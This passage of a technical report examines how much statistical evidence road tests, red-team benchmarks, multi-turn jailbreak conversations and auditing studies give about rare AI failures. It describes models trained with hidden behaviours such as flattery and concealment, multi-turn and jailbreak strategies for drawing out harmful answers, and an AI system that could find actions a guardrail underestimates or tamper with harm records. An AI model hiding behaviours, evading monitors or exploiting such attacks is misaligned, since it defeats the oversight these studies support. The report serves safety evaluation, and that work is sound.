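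Small improvements take much longer to establish. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reworks the RAND analysis and quotes its figure of 4.97 billion miles to show that a fleet is 20% better than human drivers. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the better fleet about 43, and a smaller gap could easily be luck. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the distances they calculated. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went into public use.

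### What Waymo's record can bound

A decade later, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has almost covered the 275 million miles. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) had put the total at more than 220 million three months earlier, so the fleet was adding about 4 million miles a week.

Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. It publishes rates and percentage reductions, and the approximate counts below are calculated from them. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 58 expected and three observed. The upper bounds assume that crashes occur at a constant average rate.

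| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence | Human rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | 76 | 377 |
| Airbag deployment | about 80 | 36 | 161 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 2.9 | 21 |
| Death | 0 to 3 | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.09 (RAND's national figure) |

For injuries, this is strong evidence. Even at the upper bound, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about a seventh of the human rate.

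Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, and it does not publish fatal crashes separately. Its serious crashes include fatal ones, so up to three of them could have been fatal. Even if none was, the upper bound would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's figure for human drivers. RAND's figure is also a national average over all kinds of road, which makes it a poor comparison for a city taxi fleet.

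A driverless fleet's crash rate should also be compared with the human rate of crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile, because the fleet counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is in a collision. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the lower figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

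With so few serious crashes, a single case can change the conclusion. A report by a Hunter College research programme and the group Open Plans put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Changing Lanes, a newsletter that disputes the report, points out that one incident makes up a third of the case. If so, there were probably three crashes, compared with two expected at the ride-hail rate. Even if Waymo's true rate were the same as the ride-hail rate, three or more crashes would occur by chance about a third of the time.

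### What the fleet record assumes

The bounds in the table apply to the mix of roads on which the cars were driven. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five metropolitan areas, none of which has much snow, and leaves out freeways. Human drivers have serious crashes about four times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix, so moving a fleet to another city could change its crash rate considerably even if its software stayed the same.

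The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found large differences between cities. Its analysis of about 50 million driverless miles, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, puts Waymo's crash rate 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two analyses count different events, and Waymo adjusts the human rate to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which may explain part of the disagreement.

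A clean record in one city can also be too short to prove much. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two such crashes over that distance, and would have none about 15% of the time.

The record also combines many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics and that most of the miles are recent. But the result is a bound on the average of past releases, and the newest release could be worse. At 4 million miles a week, a single release would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. Waymo therefore approves each release through a separate review against set criteria, then uses the fleet record to check whether those reviews are working.

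Developers can count a more frequent precursor, the disengagement, in which a human safety driver takes over during supervised testing because the car has failed or seems about to. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety. Nervous drivers take over needlessly, and inattentive drivers miss dangers that happen to cause no harm. As a car improves, its driver may trust it more and watch it less, so disengagements can fall partly because supervision has got worse. A long downward trend also doesn't show that the latest update improved the car.

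### Conservative Bayesian inference

If there are too few road miles, an assessor can try to use evidence from before the test. Littlewood and Strigini's calculation for aircraft software needed a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the shape of that prior, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that assessors can justify a prior that detailed.

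Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only part of a prior, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below this level". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

In the main example, a developer aims to build a car 100 times as safe as a human driver, which means a rate ε of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. Before road testing, the assessor believes with probability θ = 0.9 that the car meets this aim. The assessor needs to establish the much weaker claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, with a rate of at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

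Zhao and colleagues prove that if the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p. A car that meets the aim is then as dangerous as the assessor's statement allows, so a clean record favours it as little as possible. A car that fails the claim only just fails it, which makes it as hard as possible to detect. After n miles without a death, Bayes's rule gives the claim a probability of

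θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Setting this to 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

For θ = 0.9, the numerator is ln(19/9), or about 0.75, and n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance in the RAND calculation. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for a 10% prior belief, and the other two rows below come from the formula.

| Prior belief that the car is 100 times as safe as a human | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human |
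|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts at about 50% needs almost the same distance as in the RAND calculation. The shorter distance at 90% comes from the stronger prior belief, not from a more efficient test. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of passing the shorter test by covering 69 million miles without a death. A regulator who does not share the developer's 90% confidence therefore has little reason to accept that test. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing in a lower rate.

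To justify the 90%, Zhao and colleagues suggest giving the car a separate safety system that can bring it to a stop. If this system is simple and uses no machine learning, engineers can check it by conventional methods. The initial belief would then be based on how many of the earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to have no dangerous faults after long use. Simulated driving without failures could strengthen this belief.

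Such a history would be hard to obtain at the level in the example. The formula for past successes used for aircraft software requires eight earlier systems that all met the aim to support a 90% belief. Confirming at 95% confidence that even one of them had a rate below 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 27 billion miles of clean driving if there were no other evidence. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the example's ε may be too ambitious to defend and that more research is needed on how to support such strong beliefs. The method is more practical for modest targets. With a 90% belief that a farm vehicle fails less than once in 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 clean miles are enough to claim less than one failure in 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three.

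The partial prior can also be a stated probability that the safety system has no relevant fault. Setting ε to zero in the formula shortens the test only slightly, from 69 million to about 68.5 million miles, but it matters more over long exposure. An assessor who ends up 95% sure that a system has no design fault can be at least 95% sure that no design fault will ever cause a failure, however far the fleet drives. Zhao and colleagues do not set ε to zero for the whole car, since a tyre can burst however good the software is. They also note that long service cannot distinguish a perfect design from one whose faults cause failures extremely rarely.

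#### Deaths and updates

The advantage of a strong prior disappears after a death. By the same theorem, one death raises the requirement in the main example from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, nearly four times what the ordinary confidence bound requires. The least favourable prior now places the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile. A car that safe would almost never be in a fatal crash, so the death counts almost entirely as evidence that the car is unsafe. An assessor who could justify a higher minimum rate, for instance because other drivers will sometimes hit even a perfect car, would require fewer extra miles.

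The method can also give partial credit for the miles driven by an earlier software version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death and the developer replaces it with version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, all of A's miles count and B needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% sure, B must drive 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it must drive 170 million, which is more than the 69 million needed to test B from scratch with a 90% belief in its safety. In the 80% case, the assessor has no direct belief about B's failure rate, only a weaker belief about how B compares with A. The same figures apply if the software stays the same and the car moves to another city.

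The most cautious prior depends on the question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound is different from the one that gives the highest expected death rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other gives a result that is too optimistic.

### A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use priors to judge individual actions instead of certifying a whole system in advance. They propose a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system is considering and blocks it if the probability of harm might exceed a set ceiling. Because the guardrail assesses each situation as it arises, nobody has to predict the full range of inputs.

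The guardrail uses a list of theories, each a complete hypothesis about how the world produces the data. Every theory starts with a prior weight, and Bayes's rule shifts weight towards those that predict the observations well. Each theory also gives a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities among the theories that remain plausible. An average could hide a danger that only a few theories predict, and one of those few might be correct. Taking the highest probability on the whole list would be safe but useless, since some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action.

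The guardrail ranks theories by current weight to decide which are plausible. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose three theories have weights of 90%, 9% and 1%, and give harm probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 50%. With α at 5%, the guardrail drops the 1% theory and reports a bound of 1%. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and reports 50%. The weighted average across all three theories is about 0.7%.

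The guarantee depends on the prior weight of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of this theory's weight ever falling below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If α is smaller than δ times the starting value, the true theory therefore stays on the list throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it does, the true probability of harm never exceeds the reported bound. This holds even if the observations depend on one another or their distribution changes. For independent observations from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule uses the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability. But this rule is valid only after enough data, and the theorem does not include a figure for how much.

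Nobody knows the prior weight of the true theory, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. If the true theory is missing from the list, the guarantee does not apply. If it is on the list and has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below one in 100 million. A theory with only slightly more than that share of the weight could then block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple simulated game that lasts up to 25 moves. On each move, a player chooses one of ten actions, whose rewards depend on a hidden pattern drawn from 1,024 equally likely possibilities. A reward above a threshold counts as an explosion and ends the game, so the actions with the highest rewards tend to be the most dangerous.

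Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to zero blocked nearly every action, which prevented most deaths but also most of the reward. With α close to one, it blocked few actions and deaths were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. Each pattern starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee in this game requires α to be below about 0.00005, which is low enough to make the guardrail overcautious. The risk ceiling also matters, because if the guardrail allows a 10% risk on every move, a player who takes that risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

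Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, beginning with overcaution. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from safe actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. The guardrail also needs observations that contain information about harm. While the recording works, the data cannot distinguish a theory of harm from a theory of *recorded* harm. If α is small enough, both theories remain candidates, so the guardrail could still block an attempt to tamper with the records if the true theory treats tampering as harmful.

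The bound is also hard to compute. For realistic systems, a complete theory of the data would be too large to handle efficiently, and the guardrail would have to search for the most cautious plausible theory before every action. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights and help with the search. The guarantee applies to exact calculations, so they would still have to correct for the networks' errors. Those errors may not be random, because the AI system proposing the actions could learn to find actions whose risk the networks underestimate.

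## Clean red-team benchmarks and certificates for stated sets of prompts

Before releasing a language model, developers usually run it on a red-team benchmark, a fixed list of prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Kaur calculates how far a model's refusal of every prompt should move an assessor who is undecided between two failure rates. The method is again Bayes's rule, but with a prior over only those two rates instead of all possible rates.

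### How far a clean run shifts the odds

Call the higher rate p₁ and the lower one p₀. A model passes all n prompts with probability (1 − p₁)ⁿ if it has the higher rate and (1 − p₀)ⁿ if it has the lower. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio of a clean run:

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

To update the odds that the model has the higher rate, the assessor multiplies them by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 almost rules out the higher rate.

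AdvBench, one of the most widely cited benchmarks, has 520 prompts. A run with no harmful answers is strong evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Kaur compares a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 with a model that does so half as often. The first model is 0.77 times as likely as the second to produce a clean run, so an assessor who gave the higher rate a 50% probability before the run gives it 44% afterwards. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to 7%.

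Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁ because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports claim most often. The test does only slightly better when the higher rate is compared with a model that never fails. For a rate of one failure in 1,000, the ratio is then 0.59, which is also the chance that a model with that rate passes all 520 prompts. That rate is well below the run's zero-failure bound of 0.57%.

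If τ is the ratio an assessor wants to reach, the number of prompts needed is

n = ln τ / ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)] ≈ ln(1/τ) / (p₁ − p₀).

Kaur's figures, with p₀ again at half of p₁, are:

| Higher rate, p₁ | Clean prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
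| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The last column gives the numbers a regulator needs if they start at even odds and will approve a release only at odds of 1 to 100.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of a fixed budget as the largest shift that any one result can produce within it. If a laboratory can afford 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 72,000. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers cannot raise this ceiling. The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about cost, and a developer with cheap automated testing might manage 100 million prompts. That would lower the boundary to about one in 72 million, still far above the 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message that the hypothetical assistant would need.

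Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful answer. For 520 prompts, the clean run is the stronger evidence when p₁ is above about 1.3 in 1,000, and the single failure is stronger below that. However, the single failure counts against the safer model only when p₁ is below about 2.7 in 1,000. At a rate of 1%, for example, a model should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so a run with only one also favours the safer model.

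### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applies this arithmetic to eight published test suites, using only the number of prompts from each. The calculation assumes the same harm rates for every suite, based on published estimates: 8% for common harms, 2.5% for an intermediate category, 1% for the newest models and 0.3% for rarer harms. One of the suites is *HarmBench* (2024), a standard collection of harmful requests from which several later studies take their prompts. The table covers the five suites whose size Kaur gives, and some entries are calculated from the same formulas.

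| Suite | Prompts | Upper bound after a clean run, at 95% confidence | Chance of a clean run if the rate is 1 in 100 | Chance of a clean run if the rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 8% | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% | 4% | 73% |
| *HarmBench* | 400 | 0.75% | 2% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% | almost none | 12% |

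Seven of the eight suites are large enough to detect a failure rate of 1% at least 95% of the time, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 0.1% that reliably. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one is harder still. If the true rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement and the largest suite has a 59% chance. A developer would have to run about 3,700 prompts on each model to have an 80% chance.

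Two of the eight suites do not measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to measure how often a model refuses without reason, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim. The audit is therefore a poor ranking of suites, but the arithmetic for any given number of prompts is still correct. Developers' own reports contain too little information for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Kaur looked at nine of them and found one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with information about how closely the prompts were related. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely on pass/fail rates, and they recommend calling such a figure an "observed frequency", not a probability.

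Even a long clean run bounds the failure rate only on prompts of the same kind as those tested. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 English requests from *HarmBench* and on translated variants in 60 languages, with another model grading the answers. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the English originals, which puts the upper bound on its failure rate at 1.5%. On the translated variants it gave harmful answers 13.7% of the time, nine times that bound. Each of the 200 requests drew a harmful answer in at least one of its roughly 870 variants. English results can also overstate the failure rate on translations. Llama-3.3-70B failed on 13% of the originals but only 5.3% of the translations, so no standard adjustment could have corrected the English figures for both models.

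Benchmark prompts also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and *HarmBench* with 9,089 real questions from chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble the real questions. Kaur notes that this sample represents everyday traffic. A benchmark might still resemble what attackers type, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this.

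### Why related prompts count for less

The bounds above treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence. Benchmark authors often write many versions of one request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is zero, every prompt counts in full. If ρ is one, each family counts as a single prompt.

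Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts formed 52 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. The design effect would be 1.9, so the 520 prompts would provide as much information as about 274 independent ones. Kaur warns against putting that smaller number into the zero-failure formula, which is exact only for independent trials, and recommends a beta-binomial model that lets the failure rate vary between families. In this example, the beta-binomial model raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.57% to 0.82%. It also raises the chance that an AI system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 passes the whole benchmark, from 59% to 70%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Of the methods it compared on grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the grouping produced intervals that contained the true value as often as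 they should.

AdvBench's real families may be less favourable than this. *HarmBench* counted 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench after removing prompts that asked for the same thing in other words. If a model always treated different wordings of a request alike, its 520 refusals would count as only 58, and the upper bound would be 5%. *HarmBench* notes that different phrasings can still be informative, so the right figure lies between 0.57% and 5%.

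Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, generates about 45 questions from each rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the design effect is about 40 and roughly 5,000 questions give as much information as 130 independent ones. *FUSE* (2026) checked 200 questions about dangerous biology and chemistry for near-duplicates and counted 162 that were effectively unique, which makes the usual confidence interval about 11% too narrow. That check compares only the text, so it would miss differently worded questions that a model treats as the same.

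For harmful requests, the results of Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the correlation between a model's answers to different versions of the same request is well above zero and well below one. They turned each request into a template with blanks and filled the blanks in several ways. Olmo gave harmful answers to every filling for 1.4% of the templates, compared with the 0.03% expected if its answers had been independent. But 89% of its harmful answers came from templates on which it refused at least one other filling. Testing several versions of a request is therefore useful, as long as they aren't counted as separate requests.

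### Campaigns and reference models

A skilled red-teamer uses the answer to each prompt to choose the next one, rather than working through a fixed list. Because each attempt depends on those before it, a hundred unsuccessful attempts should not be recorded as a hundred clean trials. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again, with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the earlier campaign.

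One campaign can nevertheless be worth thousands of benchmark prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign draws the harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it reports such behaviour in an acceptable one. If n independent campaigns all come up empty, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Kaur illustrates this with invented figures. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1/9. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far, if unsafe models failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable models on one in 2,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failure multiplies the odds by 2/3, and five failures shift them slightly less than one failure of the more selective campaign. If it succeeds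 equally often against both, its failure gives no information about whether the model is unsafe.

The usual measure of a red-team method is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. This cannot distinguish the three cases, because all three campaigns succeed 90% of the time against unsafe models. To interpret a failed campaign, an assessor needs both q₁ and q₀. Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, which is a reference model known to be unsafe, and estimating q₀ requires a model known to be acceptable, which may be harder to find. An assessor who has only an upper bound on q₀ can use that bound, which is cautious because it understates the strength of the evidence from a clean result.

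In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) supply reference models on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questions each model at length, then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool, which uses another model to write many openings for the tested model to continue.

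If the investigator never raised a false alarm, these figures would mean that six failed investigations using ordinary conversation, or three using the best tool, are enough to cut the odds of a hidden behaviour tenfold. That calculation is doubtful because success depended heavily on how the target had been trained. The average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest training method and 22% for the hardest. At 22%, a tenfold cut takes ten investigations, and nobody knows which training method best resembles the way a dangerous trait would arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their narrowly trained models may be easier to expose than models whose faults developed more diffusely.

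The average also combines behaviours that the investigator almost always finds with others that it almost always misses. In one group of models, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs using ordinary conversation, but in 15 using a different tool. Six investigations using ordinary conversation would all miss the bias about two-thirds of the time. Repeating a method cannot reveal a behaviour that the method is unable to detect, so it may be better to use the same effort on different methods. The investigator also has to finish with ten guesses whatever it finds, so its success rate does not show how often it would name the same behaviour in a model that lacked it.

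Reference models also need testing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them, and seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its supposed behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than an unmodified model by a margin clearly above 20 percentage points. If a laboratory had used one of the other six to estimate q₁, a failure to find the behaviour might have been due to a weak reference model rather than a weak search.

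### Certificates for conversations

Another way to avoid the problem of related prompts is to write down how the test inputs are generated, then draw them at random. The draws are independent even if the possible inputs resemble one another, so the ordinary confidence bounds apply exactly and give a certificate for the stated distribution. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) produces such certificates for conversations of several turns, whereas 68% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use isolated single prompts.

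Wang and colleagues begin with 68 harmful goals from *HarmBench*, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each goal, they have language models write 100 less harmful questions on related subjects. If the goal is to build a bomb, some questions might be about Alfred Nobel and his work. The questions form a graph, in which two questions are connected if their similarity on a standard measure is between 0.4 and 0.8. The upper limit prevents connections between near-duplicates. A conversation is a sequence of five different questions, and 100 questions allow about nine billion such sequences.

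They define four ways of drawing a conversation:

- *Random questions.* The sampler picks each question without regard to the last, and one time in five puts a jailbreak in front of it, which is text designed to get past a model's safeguards.
- *A path through the graph.* Each question is a neighbour of the next, so the conversation stays roughly on one subject.
- *A path with a chosen ending.* The last question has to be close to the harmful goal.
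- *An adaptive path.* The sampler tends to move towards the goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal.

For each goal and method, they draw 50 conversations. GPT-4o judges whether any of the five answers reveals the information the goal specifies. In this report's terms, such an answer is a precursor, not a catastrophe. They compute a two-sided 95% confidence interval from the number of harmful conversations. The table shows the median interval across goals, using whichever of the four methods gave the highest lower bound.

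| Model | Chemistry and biology | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 1% to 17% | 0% to 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% to 11% | 20% to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10% to 34% | 32% to 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% to 49% | 43% to 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% to 82% | 72% to 94% |
| Mistral Large | 55% to 82% | 65% to 89% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures do not describe current ones. They do show that the method can establish high failure rates from few conversations. With 50 conversations per goal, Wang and colleagues could be confident that DeepSeek-R1 failed in most conversations about a typical cybercrime goal. Wang and colleagues also identify two reasons why conversations succeed where single questions fail. Unrelated questions make a refusal less likely, and earlier answers give the model context about what the user is after.

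The same 50 conversations do little to show that failures are rare. If none is harmful, the upper bound is 7.1%, the lowest the design allows. One harmful conversation in 50 gives the interval of 0% to 11% that appears twice in the table. A low median also doesn't rule out a high rate for the worst goal, because half of the goals may have rates above the median. With 68 goals and four methods, each model can have up to 272 separate intervals, and about 14 of those could miss the true rate even if everything works as intended.

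How the conversations are drawn matters as much as the model. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, the median interval is 3% to 21% with random questions and 20% to 47% with a chosen ending. Both certificates can be correct because they cover different distributions of conversations. Neither bounds the failure rate for a longer conversation, a different jailbreak or a subject outside the 68 goals. In a test on one goal, longer conversations raised the bounds for three of the five models. The intervals also apply only to the average over randomly drawn conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who knows which one can succeed every time.

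Certificates for single answers can be multiplied to cover a whole conversation, but the guarantee weakens with each turn. A model certified as safe on 99% of turns is guaranteed only a 61% chance of getting through 50 turns safely. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to slow this decline by grouping conversations by topic and separately bounding the risk of staying within a topic and the risk of moving to another. The calculation has to find the worst route between topics, so the bound holds only if the map of topics and its safety figures are right.

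Other certificates define their inputs more narrowly. *BEAVER* (2025) draws 300 prompts per task from a stated collection of attacks and contexts. In its privacy task, it calls a prompt risky if the model has more than a 10% chance of revealing an email address from a leaked set. At 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in that collection were risky for each of the five models. *Lumos* (2025) issues a certificate for each harmful request, using 50 random jailbreaks. A good certificate for one request gives no assurance about another. For the small model Qwen3-4B, with jailbreaks drawn in the same way, *Lumos* certifies a safe answer at least 79% of the time on one request and at most 21% on another.

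The definition has to include the grader too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) graded the same kinds of answers with twelve versions of the instructions to one grading model. The harmful share for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and changes of wording alone accounted for most of the variation across the models tested. A confidence interval from 50 conversations includes none of this uncertainty. Researchers can also certify the grader, but *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) ties each certificate to a distribution of prompts and to the model that wrote the answers. When a developer releases a new model, someone has to label a fresh sample of its answers and recalculate the grader's certificate.

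### A proposed certificate for the EU's AI Act

Wang and colleagues chose their own distributions, whereas Levy and Perl would have a public authority choose them. Their academic proposal is not part of the EU's AI Act, but they intend it to supply evidence that the Act already requires from developers of high-risk systems. The Act does not specify what form this evidence should take. The authority would set the acceptable failure probability and the input domain, meaning the range of variation within which the system has to work. A tester would then calculate an upper bound on the failure rate and compare it with the acceptable probability. Independent inspectors could repeat the test without seeing inside the system, and the developer would have to repeat it after any material change to the system or its use.

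The main tool, RoMA, is a program for testing systems that sort inputs into categories. It takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and rescales them if they do not. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a score is high enough to cause an error. A companion program, gRoMA, averages the results over many photographs and adds a margin for sampling error.

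The fitted curve lets RoMA report a probability far smaller than a count of failures could support. For an error rate of 10⁻⁹, the threshold has to be about six standard deviations above the average score. A sample of ordinary size contains no data that far out, so the estimate depends on the shape of the curve there. A bell curve with slightly fatter tails (Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom) looks almost the same in a sample of 1,000, but gives a probability about 400 times higher beyond that threshold.

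Levy and Perl cite tests in which RoMA came within 1% of the exact answer on small aviation networks. On a language model with random typing errors, it estimated 94.44% robustness when the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of about 5%, but it would be 1.7 million times as large as a certified failure rate of 10⁻⁹.

The RoMA case study, on a car's automatic braking system, describes the procedure but reports no measured failure rate. An authority would have to close at least two gaps. First, the ceiling is one failure in a billion operating hours, while RoMA measures failures per altered image. At 30 images a second, one failure in a billion images would mean one about every 9,300 hours. A single missed image need not cause a crash, but the certificate would have to include the conversion from failures per image to failures per hour. Second,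 the procedure starts from photographs that the system already classifies correctly, so the calculation leaves out any pedestrians the system overlooks in clear, unaltered pictures.

Levy and Perl state that the certificate gives no assurance about deliberate attacks or about conditions outside the stated domain, such as weather that the test did not include. They propose a monitor that detects when the car has left the domain and brings it to a safe state. This is sensible for a machine with a limited task, because the certificate has to cover only the conditions in which the monitor allows the car to operate.

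Levy and Perl acknowledge that the arrangement fits language models poorly, because a small change to a sentence does not act like noise in a photograph. They cite a finding that minor changes in the form of a request can switch leading models between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time. With random typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee is lost. One remedy they suggest is to narrow the domain, or to replace typing errors with substitutions of similar words, until the scores pass the test. That would weaken the best feature of the proposal, because the authority would begin to choose which inputs to certify for statistical convenience. A chatbot would also need its own version of the monitor to recognise messages unlike those in the certified domain and decline to answer them. It would have to turn away more ordinary questions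 if the domain were narrower.

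## OpenAI's simulated deployments and the choice of test inputs

A certificate for conversations drawn at random from a list of questions is little evidence of how a model will behave with ordinary users, who don't choose their messages that way. A developer who wants to turn a test result into a claim about use has to say how the test inputs are related to the inputs that users will send. OpenAI tries to make the two sets of inputs nearly the same by testing each new model on recent conversations with an older one. A short calculation shows how close they have to be.

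### What has to link the test to deployment

Let Q be the test distribution and P the deployment distribution, and let f(x) be the chance that the system fails on input x. The failure rate is the average of f(x) over inputs drawn from Q in the test, written r(Q), and over inputs drawn from P in deployment, written r(P).

If nothing links P to Q, a test record with no failures puts no limit on r(P). Suppose a chatbot fails on every message in Welsh and on no others, and its developer tests it only in English. The chatbot will pass however many tests the developer runs, but it will fail on every message if all its users write in Welsh.

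One possible link is a limit on the total variation distance, d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of inputs. If 3% of deployment messages are in Welsh and none of the test messages are, d is at least 0.03. Subtracting one failure rate from the other gives

r(P) − r(Q) = Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] f(x) ≤ d,

because f(x) is never more than 1 and the positive differences add up to d. The deployment rate is therefore at most the test rate plus d.

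Since d is added, no amount of testing can bring the bound below d. The hypothetical assistant with a billion messages a day needed a ceiling of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ per message, so d would have to be smaller than that. If d equalled that ceiling, the assistant could expect about one message a century of a kind that the test distribution would not have supplied. The developer could not confirm by sampling that d was this small either. By the rule of three, ruling out a new kind of message at that frequency takes about 110 trillion messages from real use, as many as the clean record required.

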